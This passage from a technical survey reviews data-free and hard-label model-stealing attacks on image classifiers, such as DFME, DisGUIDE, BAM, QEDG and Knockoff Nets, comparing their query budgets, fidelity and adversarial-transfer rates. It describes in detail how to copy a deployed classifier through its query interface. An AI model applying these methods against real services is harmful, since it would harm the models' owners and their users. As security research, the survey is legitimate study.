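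The substitute needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1% accuracy, or 400 for every picture in the victim's training set. With 30 million queries it reached 89.9%, compared with the victim's 95.5%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, 2 million queries brought it to 95.2%, one percentage point below the victim. But SVHN is an easy target, since even a substitute trained on the victim's answers to pure noise exceeded 84%. These query counts exclude the queries used to tune the attack, and Truong and colleagues warn that its accuracy can depend heavily on the settings.

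Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi developed a similar attack, MAZE, at the same time. It also estimates the victim's gradient from extra queries, but uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is unclear because Truong and colleagues could not reproduce the published result. Their own version reached 45.6% with 20 million queries. Later comparisons list this figure as MAZE's result, although it comes from a competing group that did not have the original code.

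### When the victim returns only labels

This way of training the generator does not work when the victim returns only hard labels. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the measured difference is nearly always zero and does not show how to update the generator.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, therefore train the generator without the victim. Their attack, DFMS-HL, gives the generator two aims. First, its images should be hard to tell apart from a reference collection, as judged by a third network called a discriminator. Second, each batch should cover all the classes evenly. The substitute judges the second aim in place of the victim, because the attacker can compute the substitute's gradient exactly and for free. If $\alpha_k$ is the average probability that the substitute gives to class $k$ over the batch, the loss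 is

$$L_{\text{class}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k.$$

With ten classes, the loss is about −2.30 when the average probabilities are equal and 0 when the substitute confidently puts every image in the same class. Without it, the generator produced very few images of some classes, and the substitute's accuracy was about six points lower.

The reference collection can be unrelated photographs or 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. Only the drawn pictures make the attack strictly data-free. With them, DFMS-HL reached 84.5% on CIFAR-10 after 8 million queries. With photographs from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it reached 92.1%. The gap was wider when the victim's task was CIFAR-100, where the drawn shapes gave 43.6% and CIFAR-10 photographs gave 72.8%.

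These budgets were small by the standards of hard-label attacks at the time. Sanyal and colleagues compare DFMS-HL with ZSDB3KD, an earlier data-free method. On victims with about 80% accuracy, ZSDB3KD reached 59.5% with 4 billion queries, and DFMS-HL reached 67.0% with 8 million. But neither of the generator's two aims directs it to inputs the substitute gets wrong, so many of the 8 million queries may have confirmed what the substitute already predicted.

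### Two substitutes that disagree

If two substitutes give an image different labels, at least one of them disagrees with the victim, and the attacker knows this before sending the image. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) uses this to search for the substitutes' mistakes without the victim's gradient. It trains two substitutes on the same images and answers, but starts them from different random weights. The generator then learns to make images on which the two substitutes' probabilities differ most.

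For each class, the loss measures the difference between the two substitutes as the standard deviation of their probabilities, which is half the gap between them. If one substitute gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.3. The attacker owns both substitutes, so training the generator uses no queries, which leaves them all for training the substitutes.

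This is a rough version of the region of disagreement from learning theory, using two classifiers instead of all those that fit the answers. It misses cases where both substitutes make the same mistake, because the generator is rewarded for images on which they disagree. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks could in theory converge to the same wrong predictions everywhere, although this did not happen in their experiments.

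DisGUIDE also uses the class-balancing loss from DFMS-HL and experience replay. It stores up to a million past queries with their answers, and after each new batch it trains the substitutes on three stored batches. The table compares the substitutes' accuracy in percent. The victims' accuracy was about 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Victim's answers | CIFAR-10 | Queries | CIFAR-100 | Queries |
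|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | soft labels | 88.1 | 20 million | – | – |
| DFMS, soft-label version | soft labels | 91.2 | 20 million | – | – |
| DisGUIDE | soft labels | 94.0 | 20 million | 69.5 | 10 million |
| DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | hard labels | 84.5 | 8 million | 43.6 | 10 million |
| DisGUIDE | hard labels | 87.9 | 8 million | 62.0 | 10 million |

DisGUIDE needed 3.1 million queries on average to match DFME's 88.1%. It needed 4.0 million on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 million on CIFAR-100 to match DFMS-HL.

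DisGUIDE's hard-label lead on CIFAR-10 is somewhat uncertain. Over five runs, the 95% confidence interval extended 1.7 points either way, which is half the lead. DisGUIDE also turned one in eight of its generated images grey. Without this step, its accuracy was 85.5%, only one point above DFMS-HL, whose drawn shapes were also grey. DisGUIDE's final output averages the predictions of two substitutes, which is usually more accurate than using a single network. The 18-point lead on CIFAR-100 is too large for these differences to explain easily.

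*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter between the generator and the victim. The attacker generates several times more images than they intend to send, then classifies them all with the substitutes. The attacker sends the same number of images from each predicted class, choosing those on which the substitutes disagree most. If some classes have too few images, the attacker fills half of the shortfall with the remaining images that have the highest disagreement and the rest with random ones. CaBaGE also uses several generators and a replay memory that favours difficult images. With DisGUIDE's query budgets and hard labels, it gained 1.35 points over DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and 5.73 on CIFAR-100. It needed up to 75.7% fewer queries to match earlier attacks. Unlike the other attacks, it does not assume that the attacker knows the number of classes in advance.

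*SCME* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) blends pairs of generated images to get closer to the victim's boundary, as attackers with seed samples do. To vary the images, it also trains the generator to keep the substitute's internal representations of them far apart. With hard labels and 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10, 91.3% of the adversarial examples made with a standard method transferred to the victim, compared with 84.3% for the best competing attack. On MNIST, 78.5% transferred, but only about 10% produced the specific wrong class the attacker wanted, which is roughly chance level with ten classes. The substitute therefore helped the attacker make the victim misclassify images, but was little help in identifying which class lay on the other side of the boundary.

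### Searching for the victim's low-confidence inputs

Disagreement between two substitutes is an indirect sign of where the victim's boundary lies. If the victim returns probabilities, the attacker can look for the boundary directly. Biton Dor and Mirsky do this with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes random variants of them. Their attack, BAM, has no generator and works as follows:

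1. Create $N$ images of random noise and query the victim with all of them.
2. Rank the images by the highest class probability in each answer, and keep the $k$ images for which it is lowest.
3. Create $N$ new images by adding random noise to the ones kept. The noise changes each pixel by at most a tenth of the range that the pixel covers in the current batch.
4. Query the victim with the new images and repeat from step 2.

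Finally, the attacker trains one substitute on all the collected images and answers. For CIFAR-10, the attack used about 820,000 queries, with $N = 20{,}000$ and $k = 6{,}000$.

Suppose the victim returns the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for three images. The search ranks the third highest, which is on the boundary between two classes. A variant with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would rank higher still, so later rounds drift along that boundary towards places where three or more classes meet. Biton Dor and Mirsky welcome this drift because it keeps the search from staying at the first boundary point it finds. Once the search eventually settles, further rounds bring little improvement, so they suggest restarting it from new random images.

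The ranking needs the highest probability for every image, so BAM does not work with hard labels. But the search doesn't use the substitute, so a poor substitute can't make the search worse.

According to the abstract of the BAM paper, BAM needs 10 to 600 times fewer queries than other attacks and raises transfer success from 60% to 82%. The factor of 10 is relative to DFME and to DeGAN, which uses a generator trained on related images. The factor of 600 and the rise in transfer success are relative to Black-Box Ripper, which draws millions of images from a pre-trained generator and trains the substitute on those that the victim classifies most confidently.

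Each cell in the next table gives the substitute's accuracy, the transfer success of its adversarial examples (both in percent) and the number of queries in millions. The victims' accuracy was 93.1% on Fashion-MNIST, 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on a set of photographs of ten monkey species. The "confident images" row shows a version of BAM that reverses the ranking and keeps the images the victim classifies with the highest confidence.

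| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Monkey species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 58.5 / 36.0 / 10 | 58.0 / 35.0 / 10 | 61.7 / 10.7 / 9.2 |
| Black-Box Ripper | 83.0 / 44.0 / 410 | 71.0 / 86.6 / 604 | 63.0 / 49.7 / 86 |
| BAM, confident images | 73.9 / 74.6 / 0.62 | 73.7 / 88.9 / 0.82 | 68.3 / 48.2 / 1.41 |
| BAM | 86.3 / 87.6 / 0.62 | 74.6 / 90.4 / 0.82 | 73.5 / 68.7 / 1.41 |

The claimed range of savings summarizes these counts fairly, although the ratios run from 6.5 for DFME on the monkey photographs to about 740 for Black-Box Ripper on CIFAR-10. The average rise in transfer success doesn't show the large difference between datasets. The rise was 44 points on Fashion-MNIST but less than 4 on CIFAR-10.

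The reversed version helps separate the effect of the search from the effect of the boundary. It used just as few queries, so the reduction in queries comes from the search method. Its transfer success averaged 70.6%, about halfway between Black-Box Ripper's 60.1% and BAM's 82.2%, which suggests that about half of the improvement came from querying near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, doing so made almost no difference to accuracy or transfer. In the first few rounds, the search for confident images produced the more accurate copy, so an attacker who can make very few queries might not benefit from querying near the boundary.

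Biton Dor and Mirsky also suspect that a copy trained only on boundary images has inaccurate gradients far from the boundary. This would matter because most methods for making adversarial examples start from an ordinary picture and follow the copy's gradient to the boundary. Their test gave weak evidence for mixing in images classified with high confidence. When these replaced half of the boundary images, at nearly the same query budget, transfer success rose from 87.6% to 90.7% on Fashion-MNIST but fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and by 25 points on the monkey photographs.

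The competing attacks also did much worse than in their own papers. On CIFAR-10, DFME reached 58%, down from 88.1% in its original experiment, and DisGUIDE reached 36%, down from 94.0%. The victims were different and DFME had only half as many queries, which may explain part of the gap. But Biton Dor and Mirsky also ran DFME with its default settings, so Truong and colleagues' warning about sensitivity to settings applies. The comparison between BAM and its reversed version is more reliable, because only the ranking differs.

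### Aiming at the boundary with hard labels

An attacker who receives only hard labels can't rank images by the victim's confidence and has to rely on the substitute again. Pei and colleagues do this with a generator that learns to minimise three losses together:

$$L_G = L_{\text{clf}} + \alpha L_{\text{harm}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}.$$

The objective in the QEDG (Query Efficient Data Generation) attack has three terms. The first is the classification loss, which tends to miss the disputed region, and the other two correct for this.

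The *harmony loss* is the variance of the substitute's class scores, averaged over the generated images. If the scores are probabilities $q_k$ for $K$ classes, their mean is always $1/K$, and the variance for one image is

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(q_k(x)-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2.$$

With ten classes, the variance of the substitute's predicted probabilities is 0.09 if it is certain of one class, 0.04 if two classes share the probability equally, 0.023 if three do, and 0 if all ten do. An image exactly on the boundary between "cat" and "dog" therefore still has a substantial loss, which the generator can reduce by making the image look a little more like a ship and a frog as well. With the harmony loss alone, the images gather where all the classes meet, and most of the boundary between individual pairs of classes gets no queries. A good copy needs queries along those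 pairwise boundaries more, because a real photograph may look like both a cat and a dog but hardly like all ten classes at once.

BAM drifts towards the same junctions, and BEST, the attack that uses uncertain examples, is designed to find them. But BEST's queries stay spread out because they start from different photographs, which a generator doesn't have.

The *diversity loss* has to provide the variety instead. It is the negative of the average dissimilarity between generated images, which Pei and colleagues measure by the cosine of the angle between them, and is meant to push images of the same class apart. It contains no information about the boundary, so spreading images along the boundary takes all three terms. The classification loss pulls each image towards its chosen class, the harmony loss pulls it back towards uncertainty, and the diversity loss keeps it away from the others.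 In tests on MNIST, the attack worked best when the terms had similar magnitudes, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.7$.

After each batch of queries, the attacker stores the images and labels and trains the substitute on everything stored so far. Disputed images count five times as much in training. To get extra training data without new queries, the attacker flips the undisputed images horizontally or vertically, or rotates them, and reuses the victim's labels.

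Pei and colleagues found that altering the images mostly didn't change the victim's labels. They attribute this to undisputed images lying further from the victim's boundary. This explanation is plausible early in the attack but less so later, when the two boundaries are close together and both models can agree on an image right beside them.

The main experiments used ResNet-34 victims, ResNet-18 substitutes and hard labels. Agreement in the table is Cohen's kappa, which is 0% if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 100% if they always agree, so it is lower than fidelity. On CIFAR-10, where chance agreement is about 10%, a kappa of 39.5% corresponds to a fidelity of roughly 45%. The last two columns show results for the most accurate competing attack in the same tests.

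| Dataset | QEDG queries | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Best competitor and its queries | Its accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.2 | 78.0 | DFTA, 20,000 | 64.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 55.0 | 50.9 | DFTA, 20,000 | 47.0 |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.6 | 62.4 | IDEAL, 50,000 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.9 | 39.5 | DFTA, 50,000 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.3 | 23.6 | DFME, 2 million | 20.2 |

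QEDG beat DFTA and IDEAL, two data-free attacks designed to save queries, on every dataset while using fewer queries. Pei and colleagues also copied a digit classifier trained through Microsoft's Azure service, which does not disclose the model's design. QEDG reached about the same accuracy with 20,000 queries as DFTA did with 100,000.

The tests did not include DFMS-HL, DisGUIDE or CaBaGE, so they can't show that QEDG is the most efficient hard-label attack. They included DFME, but with hard labels, which its gradient estimates can't use, and on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries instead of 20 million. It reached 12.4%, barely better than guessing. Small query budgets also limit what any of these attacks can achieve. QEDG reached 43.9% on CIFAR-10, far below DisGUIDE's 87.9%, but DisGUIDE used more than 250 times as many queries.

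Pei and colleagues also switched the parts of QEDG on and off on CIFAR-10. The table shows the substitute's accuracy in percent.

| Terms added to the classification loss | Without flips and rotations | With flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.9 |
| Harmony | 23.1 | 31.2 |
| Diversity | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Harmony and diversity | 38.8 | 43.8 |

Diversity contributed by far the most. The harmony loss, which is meant to move queries to the boundary, lowered accuracy in two of the three comparisons and raised it by only 1.9 points in the third. Without repeated runs, that gain could be chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence for spreading the queries out than for moving them to the boundary.

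Transfer success hardly varied between versions of the attack, so it is a weak test of the boundary term. The version with 23.1% accuracy had a transfer success of 67.9%, and the full attack had 72.9%. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, QEDG led the best competitor by about one point or less with each of the three methods for making adversarial examples. These tests allowed changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, which makes transfer easier. QEDG's lead was clearer on MNIST, where it reached 50.2% with one of the methods, compared with 39.2% for DFTA and 47.4% for an attack that used 500,000 queries.

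QEDG does nothing to make its images realistic. In their conclusion, Pei and colleagues concede that the images from their attack and from existing ones "lack any semantic information". Rosenthal and colleagues likewise report that DisGUIDE's images look nothing like the victim's training data. When the generator makes an image for the class "cat", the substitute assigns it to that class, but a person would see no cat in it.

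## Similarity to the victim's domain and how much it matters

DisGUIDE's images look nothing like those in CIFAR-10, yet its substitute model classified 87.9% of the test images correctly after 8 million hard-label queries. An attacker with suitable photographs can reach the same accuracy with a few thousand queries. What makes a photograph suitable is less clear, because papers on model stealing call data "similar" for at least four different reasons.

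### Four senses of similarity

Queries can resemble the victim's inputs in several ways, and a set of queries can have some of these properties without others. They can *look like* the inputs, so that a person would accept each picture as a road sign or a cat. They can *match the statistical distribution* of the inputs, with each kind of picture appearing about as often as in real use. They can *cover all the classes*, so that the victim returns enough of every label. They can also be *as hard to classify* as the inputs, with a similar share of blurred, cropped or ambiguous pictures.

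In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator. The prompt "airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight. Each image looked right, but the set contained no parked aircraft, so its distribution was wrong. The prompt "plane" gave more variety. "Bird photo" produced birds of one size and colour, so the researchers replaced it with a list of about thirty kinds of bird.

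Conversely, queries can match some statistics of the real distribution and still look wrong. Such cases are harder to find, because queries that matched the distribution in every respect would also look right. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues attacked a language model that classifies how two sentences relate. Some of their queries were real words in random order, which don't look like sentences but share many common words with the victim's data. The victim classified them with high confidence, and they worked surprisingly well. Strings of random letters helped much less.

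The class-balancing loss of Sanyal and colleagues spreads a batch evenly over ten classes of animals and vehicles, even when the generator was trained only on drawings of triangles and circles. The batch then covers all the classes but doesn't resemble images from the victim's domain. If the victim is a traffic-sign classifier, a thousand photographs of stop signs do resemble its domain, but they cover only one class.

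The diffusion images looked like the right objects and covered all ten classes, but they were too easy to learn. After only 1,000 queries, the substitutes labelled 93% to 96% of held-out generated images correctly. With 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of substitute labelled only about 82% of real images correctly. This difference appeared only when a new model had to learn from the images. The best victim, which had already learned the task, was about equally accurate on both sets, with 96.8% on the generated images and 97.1% on the real ones.

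### A boundary far from natural data

Fidelity counts agreement on test inputs, and these normally come from the victim's domain. Let $p$ be the distribution of real inputs and $R$ any region of the input space. The share of real inputs on which the two models disagree is

$$1-F = P_p(s \neq v,\ x\in R) + P_p(s\neq v,\ x\notin R).$$

Copying the boundary inside $R$ perfectly removes only the first term, which is at most $P_p(R)$. If one real input in a million falls in $R$, a perfect copy there adds at most 0.0001 percentage points of fidelity. The sparse zone between two classes also contains few real inputs, but adversarial examples pass through it when they move from one class to the other. Few of them pass through a region of coloured noise, so copying the boundary there usually does little to improve transferability either.

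Queries in $R$ can still help if they reveal something about the boundary elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a victim that separates two classes by the line $y = \alpha x$. Real inputs have $x$ between 20 and 80, but the attacker, who can query from 0 to 100, does not know this. If the same line continues over the whole range, the attacker has one number to estimate, and two points are enough wherever they lie. If the victim instead follows a different line below 20 and another above 80, each with its own slope and intercept, there are five numbers to estimate and the attacker needs at least six points. With two extra lines on each side, there are nine numbers and the minimum is ten points. The boundary between 20 and 80 is the same in every case, but an attacker who doesn't know that real inputs lie in that range has to copy the rest as well.

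Real classifiers fall between these cases. On house numbers, pure noise was enough to train a substitute with over 84% accuracy. On handwritten digits, the line searches that started from noise produced a substitute that agreed with the victim on nearly all random inputs but only 6.3% of real digits. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, says that copies made by perturbing seed images to approximate the boundary have much lower accuracy than other copies. That is true of many published results, but attackers who use this method usually start with very few real pictures, so the lower accuracy may be due to the lack of real pictures rather than the boundary queries.

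An attacker can't tell from the victim's confidence which inputs belong to its domain. Shafran and colleagues sent random images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that it gave 59% of them a top probability above 90%. When they halved the classifier's raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which makes every answer less confident, the share fell to 0.00001%. They use the second figure to estimate how often a random query lands in the domain. But the images and the labels were the same both times, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the scaling.

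### The case for unrelated photographs

Noise may be a poor query, but an attacker without suitable data might still try ordinary photographs of other things. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a copy needs no data from the problem domain. The method sends random natural images from the internet to the victim and trains a substitute on those images and the hard labels the victim returns. The extended study, published under the same short title (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2021), explains why this might work. Earlier research had found images that no person could recognise but that networks classified with 99% confidence, so a network clearly gives definite answers far outside its task. Those answers might contain enough of what the victim has learned to train a copy. If the victim assigned some classes too rarely, the attackers repeated the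 few images with those labels, which balanced the training set but added no new information about the rare classes.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, made a similar claim for larger victims that return probabilities. Their attacker sees only these probabilities for each image and does not know the victim's training data, its architecture, or what its classes mean. They report that querying with random images from a different distribution than the training data produces a copy that performs well, that the copy may have a different architecture from the victim, and that choosing images by reinforcement learning saves queries in some settings. They also made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service for as little as $30.

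Some of the Knockoff Nets experiments used data related to the victim's domain. According to Correia-Silva and colleagues, the experiments used three pools of images. The first was the victim's own training images without their labels, the second mixed the training images of all the victims with public collections, and the third contained only public images, from ImageNet and a similar collection called OpenImages.

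Public images may be related to the victim's domain. ImageNet, for example, contains many kinds of dogs, birds, ships and trucks, and these four categories are also CIFAR-10 classes. When Shafran and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets attack, ImageNet pictures helped most against classifiers of indoor scenes and of everyday objects. The researchers suspect this is because those tasks resemble ImageNet.

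Their CIFAR-10 experiments include a cleaner test, in which the attacker had 500 original pictures and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with photographs of house numbers. With hard labels, the substitute reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 26.4% when random noise replaced the house numbers. The house numbers don't look like CIFAR-10 pictures or show its classes of animals and vehicles, but they have edges, shading and backgrounds like other photographs, and these seem to help a great deal.

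Unrelated images can make up for their lack of resemblance to the victim's domain if the attacker uses many more of them. In a comparison compiled by Oliynyk and colleagues, the Copycat attack on CIFAR-10 reached 94.0% accuracy with 3.4 million queries using unrelated images and 90.0% with 269,000 queries using problem-domain images, against 95.3% for the victim. Because the first attack used about 13 times as many queries, these results don't show that unrelated images work better for the same number of queries.

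The success of Knockoff Nets may also depend on pretraining. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Atli, Szyller and colleagues found in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) that the attack worked well even when the substitute's architecture differed from the victim's, provided that both started from pretrained networks. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.6% accuracy, 100,000 queries with unrelated images produced a substitute with 88.2% accuracy when the victim returned probabilities and 53.6% when it returned only labels.

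Hard-label attacks can exceed this last figure. The victims of Jindal and colleagues also returned only labels, and random ImageNet pictures gave 76.9% fidelity after 30,000 queries. Results for the same kind of data can differ even more widely. Among the hard-label attacks with unrelated images that Oliynyk and colleagues list, one reached 31.2% accuracy with 8,000 queries and another 71.7% with 8,400. The paper with the lower result also tried 8,000 queries with original data and got 59.0%, less than the other attack achieved with unrelated images. Comparing results across papers therefore reveals little about the effect of similarity, because the training of the substitute can matter more than the choice of pictures.

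### The same attack with three kinds of pictures

Oliynyk and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one factor at a time. They trained three CIFAR-10 victims that returned only hard labels:

- SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters and 91.8% accuracy, trained from scratch;
- a ResNet-34 with about 21 million parameters and 93.6% accuracy, also trained from scratch;
- a second ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, with 97.1% accuracy.

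They attacked each victim in 180 ways, combining three substitute architectures, three kinds of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing or altering the queries. The images were original CIFAR-10 images, problem-domain images from CINIC-10 and the diffusion images. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and takes most of its images from ImageNet. The rest come from CIFAR-10, so the CINIC-10 results will be somewhat too good unless the experimenters removed those images.

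The table gives fidelity in percent for randomly chosen queries to the pretrained victim. The substitute was a ResNet-18, also pretrained on ImageNet.

| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 73.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 91.8 |
| Diffusion images | 67.1 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 74.0 |

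With more queries, the gap between CINIC-10 and the original data shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7, while the gap between diffusion images and the original data grew from 15.6 points to 21.4. By the end of the attack, 45,000 diffusion images gave about the same fidelity as 1,000 CINIC-10 images.

The three kinds of pictures ranked the same for the other two victims. At 45,000 queries, they led to fidelities of 93.4%, 89.6% and 77.3% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and 91.7%, 87.8% and 78.8% for SimpleNet.

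Pretraining the substitute hides part of the effect of similarity, because a model that has already learned from a million photographs needs to learn less from its queries. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a SimpleNet substitute from scratch, 1,000 queries to the pretrained victim gave 48.2% fidelity with original data, 39.3% with CINIC-10 and only 23.6% with diffusion images. At 45,000 queries the figures were 90.3%, 81.7% and 51.0%, so the gap between original data and diffusion images was nearly twice as large as with the pretrained substitute. Fidelity with diffusion images rose to about 68% when the victim had also been trained from scratch.

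Oliynyk and colleagues call the attack with diffusion images data-free, in the looser sense of the term. The attacker needs to know the class names to write the descriptions.

### What the attacker believes about the copy

An attacker normally has no test set from the victim's domain, so they have to judge the copy on held-out pictures of the kind they queried. This estimate was close to the true result with original data, but too high for one of the other two kinds and too low for the other. The next table shows fidelity in percent for the attack in the previous table.

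| Attacker's pictures | Queries | On the attacker's own held-out pictures | On CIFAR-10 test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 83.5 | 91.8 |
| Diffusion images | 1,000 | 95.5 | 67.1 |
| Diffusion images | 45,000 | 97.5 | 74.0 |

After 1,000 queries, an attacker who tested the copy on diffusion images would think it nearly perfect, even though it disagreed with the victim on a third of real images. The attacker would also miss the drop in fidelity on real images from 70.6% to 69.2% between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, because fidelity on diffusion images stayed at 97.1%.

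Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that problem-domain data should be at least as complex as the original data. Their comparison can't quite establish this. CINIC-10 is harder than the diffusion images, but it also consists of real photographs and probably has a more natural distribution. Any of these differences could explain its better results. Making generated pictures harder without making them more realistic would separate the effects.

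### Copying the victim's mistakes

Similar data helped the substitutes to learn the task, but much less to learn the victim's errors. Let $A$ be the victim's accuracy and $J$ the share of test inputs that both models label correctly. The substitute reproduces the victim's wrong labels at the rate

$$m = \frac{F-J}{1-A}.$$

With 45,000 original pictures and a substitute of the same architecture as the victim, the pretrained ResNet-34 gave $F = 96.84\%$, $J = 95.37\%$ and $A = 97.14\%$. The victim therefore mislabelled 286 of the 10,000 test pictures, and the substitute gave the same wrong label for 147 of them, so $m$ is 51.4%. For SimpleNet, $m$ was 43.6%, and for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch it was 21.1%. The substitutes matched between 94.8% and 98.4% of the victims' correct labels.

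One likely reason is that the victim was trained on the original pictures. It probably labels nearly all of them correctly, so its answers contain few mistakes for the substitute to copy. Some mistakes the two models share may not be copied, because separately trained models can fail on the same difficult picture in the same way.

Original data has no clear advantage in reproducing the victim's mistakes. The ResNet-18 substitute from the first table reproduced 125 of the pretrained victim's 286 mistakes when trained on 45,000 original pictures, 134 when trained on CINIC-10 and 104 when trained on the diffusion images. Almost all the difference in fidelity between the three kinds of data came from pictures that the victim had labelled correctly.

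A more accurate victim tends to give a more faithful copy, because correct labels are easier to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but fidelity can exceed it. In one of their attacks, a ResNet-34 substitute agreed with its victim, SimpleNet, on 91.95% of test pictures, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. The substitute classified 96.3% of the pictures correctly.

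### Choosing and altering the generated pictures

Oliynyk and colleagues also tested whether better queries could compensate for poor data. One attack used active learning to select diffusion images that were close to the substitute's boundary and different from one another. Another sent random diffusion images together with versions altered by DeepFool, and a third altered the selected images instead of random ones. The table shows how many percentage points of fidelity each method gained or lost compared with random selection. Each cell gives the results for SimpleNet, the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and the pretrained ResNet-34, in that order.

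| Queries | Active learning | DeepFool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.8 / +1.9 / +1.1 | −2.8 / −0.5 / −2.3 | −2.8 / −0.9 / −2.6 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 / +3.1 / −2.2 | −3.0 / +0.9 / −3.2 | −2.8 / +4.7 / −2.7 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 / +5.2 / +5.0 | −3.8 / +2.8 / −0.2 | +0.9 / +2.3 / +4.2 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 / +2.6 / +4.5 | −1.2 / +0.3 / +3.0 | −1.8 / +1.7 / +5.6 |
| 45,000 | – | −1.1 / +0.9 / +0.5 | +0.4 / +0.3 / +1.7 |

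Active learning helped against all three victims at 10,000 and 20,000 queries, but not reliably below that. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that a substitute trained on very few answers can't yet be used to pick out the valuable pictures. Active learning has no result at 45,000 queries because the attacker sends every picture at that point. DeepFool lowered fidelity in nine of fifteen cases, including all five against SimpleNet.

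Many of these differences are too small to trust. Without a selection method, fidelity to the pretrained victim fell by about three points between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, even though the attacker had more data, so a gain of one or two points may well be chance. The gains from active learning at 10,000 queries are more convincing, at 3.3 points against SimpleNet and about five against the other two victims. These gains brought fidelity to between 75.6% and 78.6%, but an attacker with 1,000 original pictures and no selection method still did better.

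The altered pictures did not help with adversarial examples either. Oliynyk and colleagues measured transferability with DeepFool and found that it ranged from 0% to 16%. They suspect that DeepFool's changes are too small to carry over to the victim, so the low rates may reflect the choice of DeepFool more than the quality of the copies.

### The victim as a labeller

If similar data matters this much, the substitute's accuracy may come more from the attacker's images than from the victim. Shafran and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker part of the victim's training set and training separate substitutes on the victim's probabilities, the victim's hard labels and the dataset's true labels. The three substitutes reached nearly the same accuracy. With 30% of the training set, they also learned at about the same speed. They conclude that the victim serves merely as a "labeling oracle",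 which does the work of a human annotator and reveals little else.

The victim's probabilities helped more when the attacker had little original data. When the attacker had 1% of the training set and used random noise for the remaining queries, the probabilities raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. With 10% of the training set, they raised it only from 81.3% to 82.6%. Extra queries also helped more when the attacker had less original data, improving the result by up to 50% with 1% of the data but by at most 1.4% with half of it.

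Shafran and colleagues then tested how much the benefit of these extra queries depends on the victim's behaviour outside its domain. They built a modified victim that returns its real answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold it returns a made-up answer, but similar inputs get similar made-up answers, which creates false boundaries that a substitute can learn. Attackers with little original data then lost most of the benefit of the extra queries, and some did worse than if they had sent only their original pictures.

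The experiment shows that attacks with unrelated queries depend on informative answers outside the victim's domain. The unmodified victim gave such answers, and the experiment does not show that other ordinary victims fail to. The modification also made the victim less useful to its real users. In the setting that used the flattened probabilities, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% at a threshold of 75%, and to 60.4% at a threshold of 95%. Shafran and colleagues present the modified victim as a measuring instrument, not a defence.

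### Whether the threat is exaggerated

From these results, Shafran and colleagues infer that the practical threat of model stealing is "often exaggerated", because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that many experiments give the attacker data that a real one might lack. Later experiments still do this. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) splits each dataset into 60% for the victim, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing, even when it runs Knockoff Nets, an attack known for using unrelated images. Success under such conditions is weak evidence of what an attacker could do starting with no data.

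An attacker who lacks the victim's training set may still be able to collect similar pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues consider this highly plausible for images and note that only 18% of the attacks they reviewed used problem-domain data. They reached over 91% fidelity with 45,000 CINIC-10 pictures and none of the original data.

Labels from a victim can also be cheaper than labels from human annotators. At the per-query prices Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed, 100,000 answers would have cost at most $50, compared with at least $2,000 for labelling CIFAR-10 by hand. Specialised services may charge far more, but their labels are expensive to get elsewhere too, as Shafran and colleagues accept for medical data. Shafran and colleagues also measure success by accuracy alone, but an attacker who wants to make adversarial examples needs the particular victim's decision boundary, which annotators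 can't supply.

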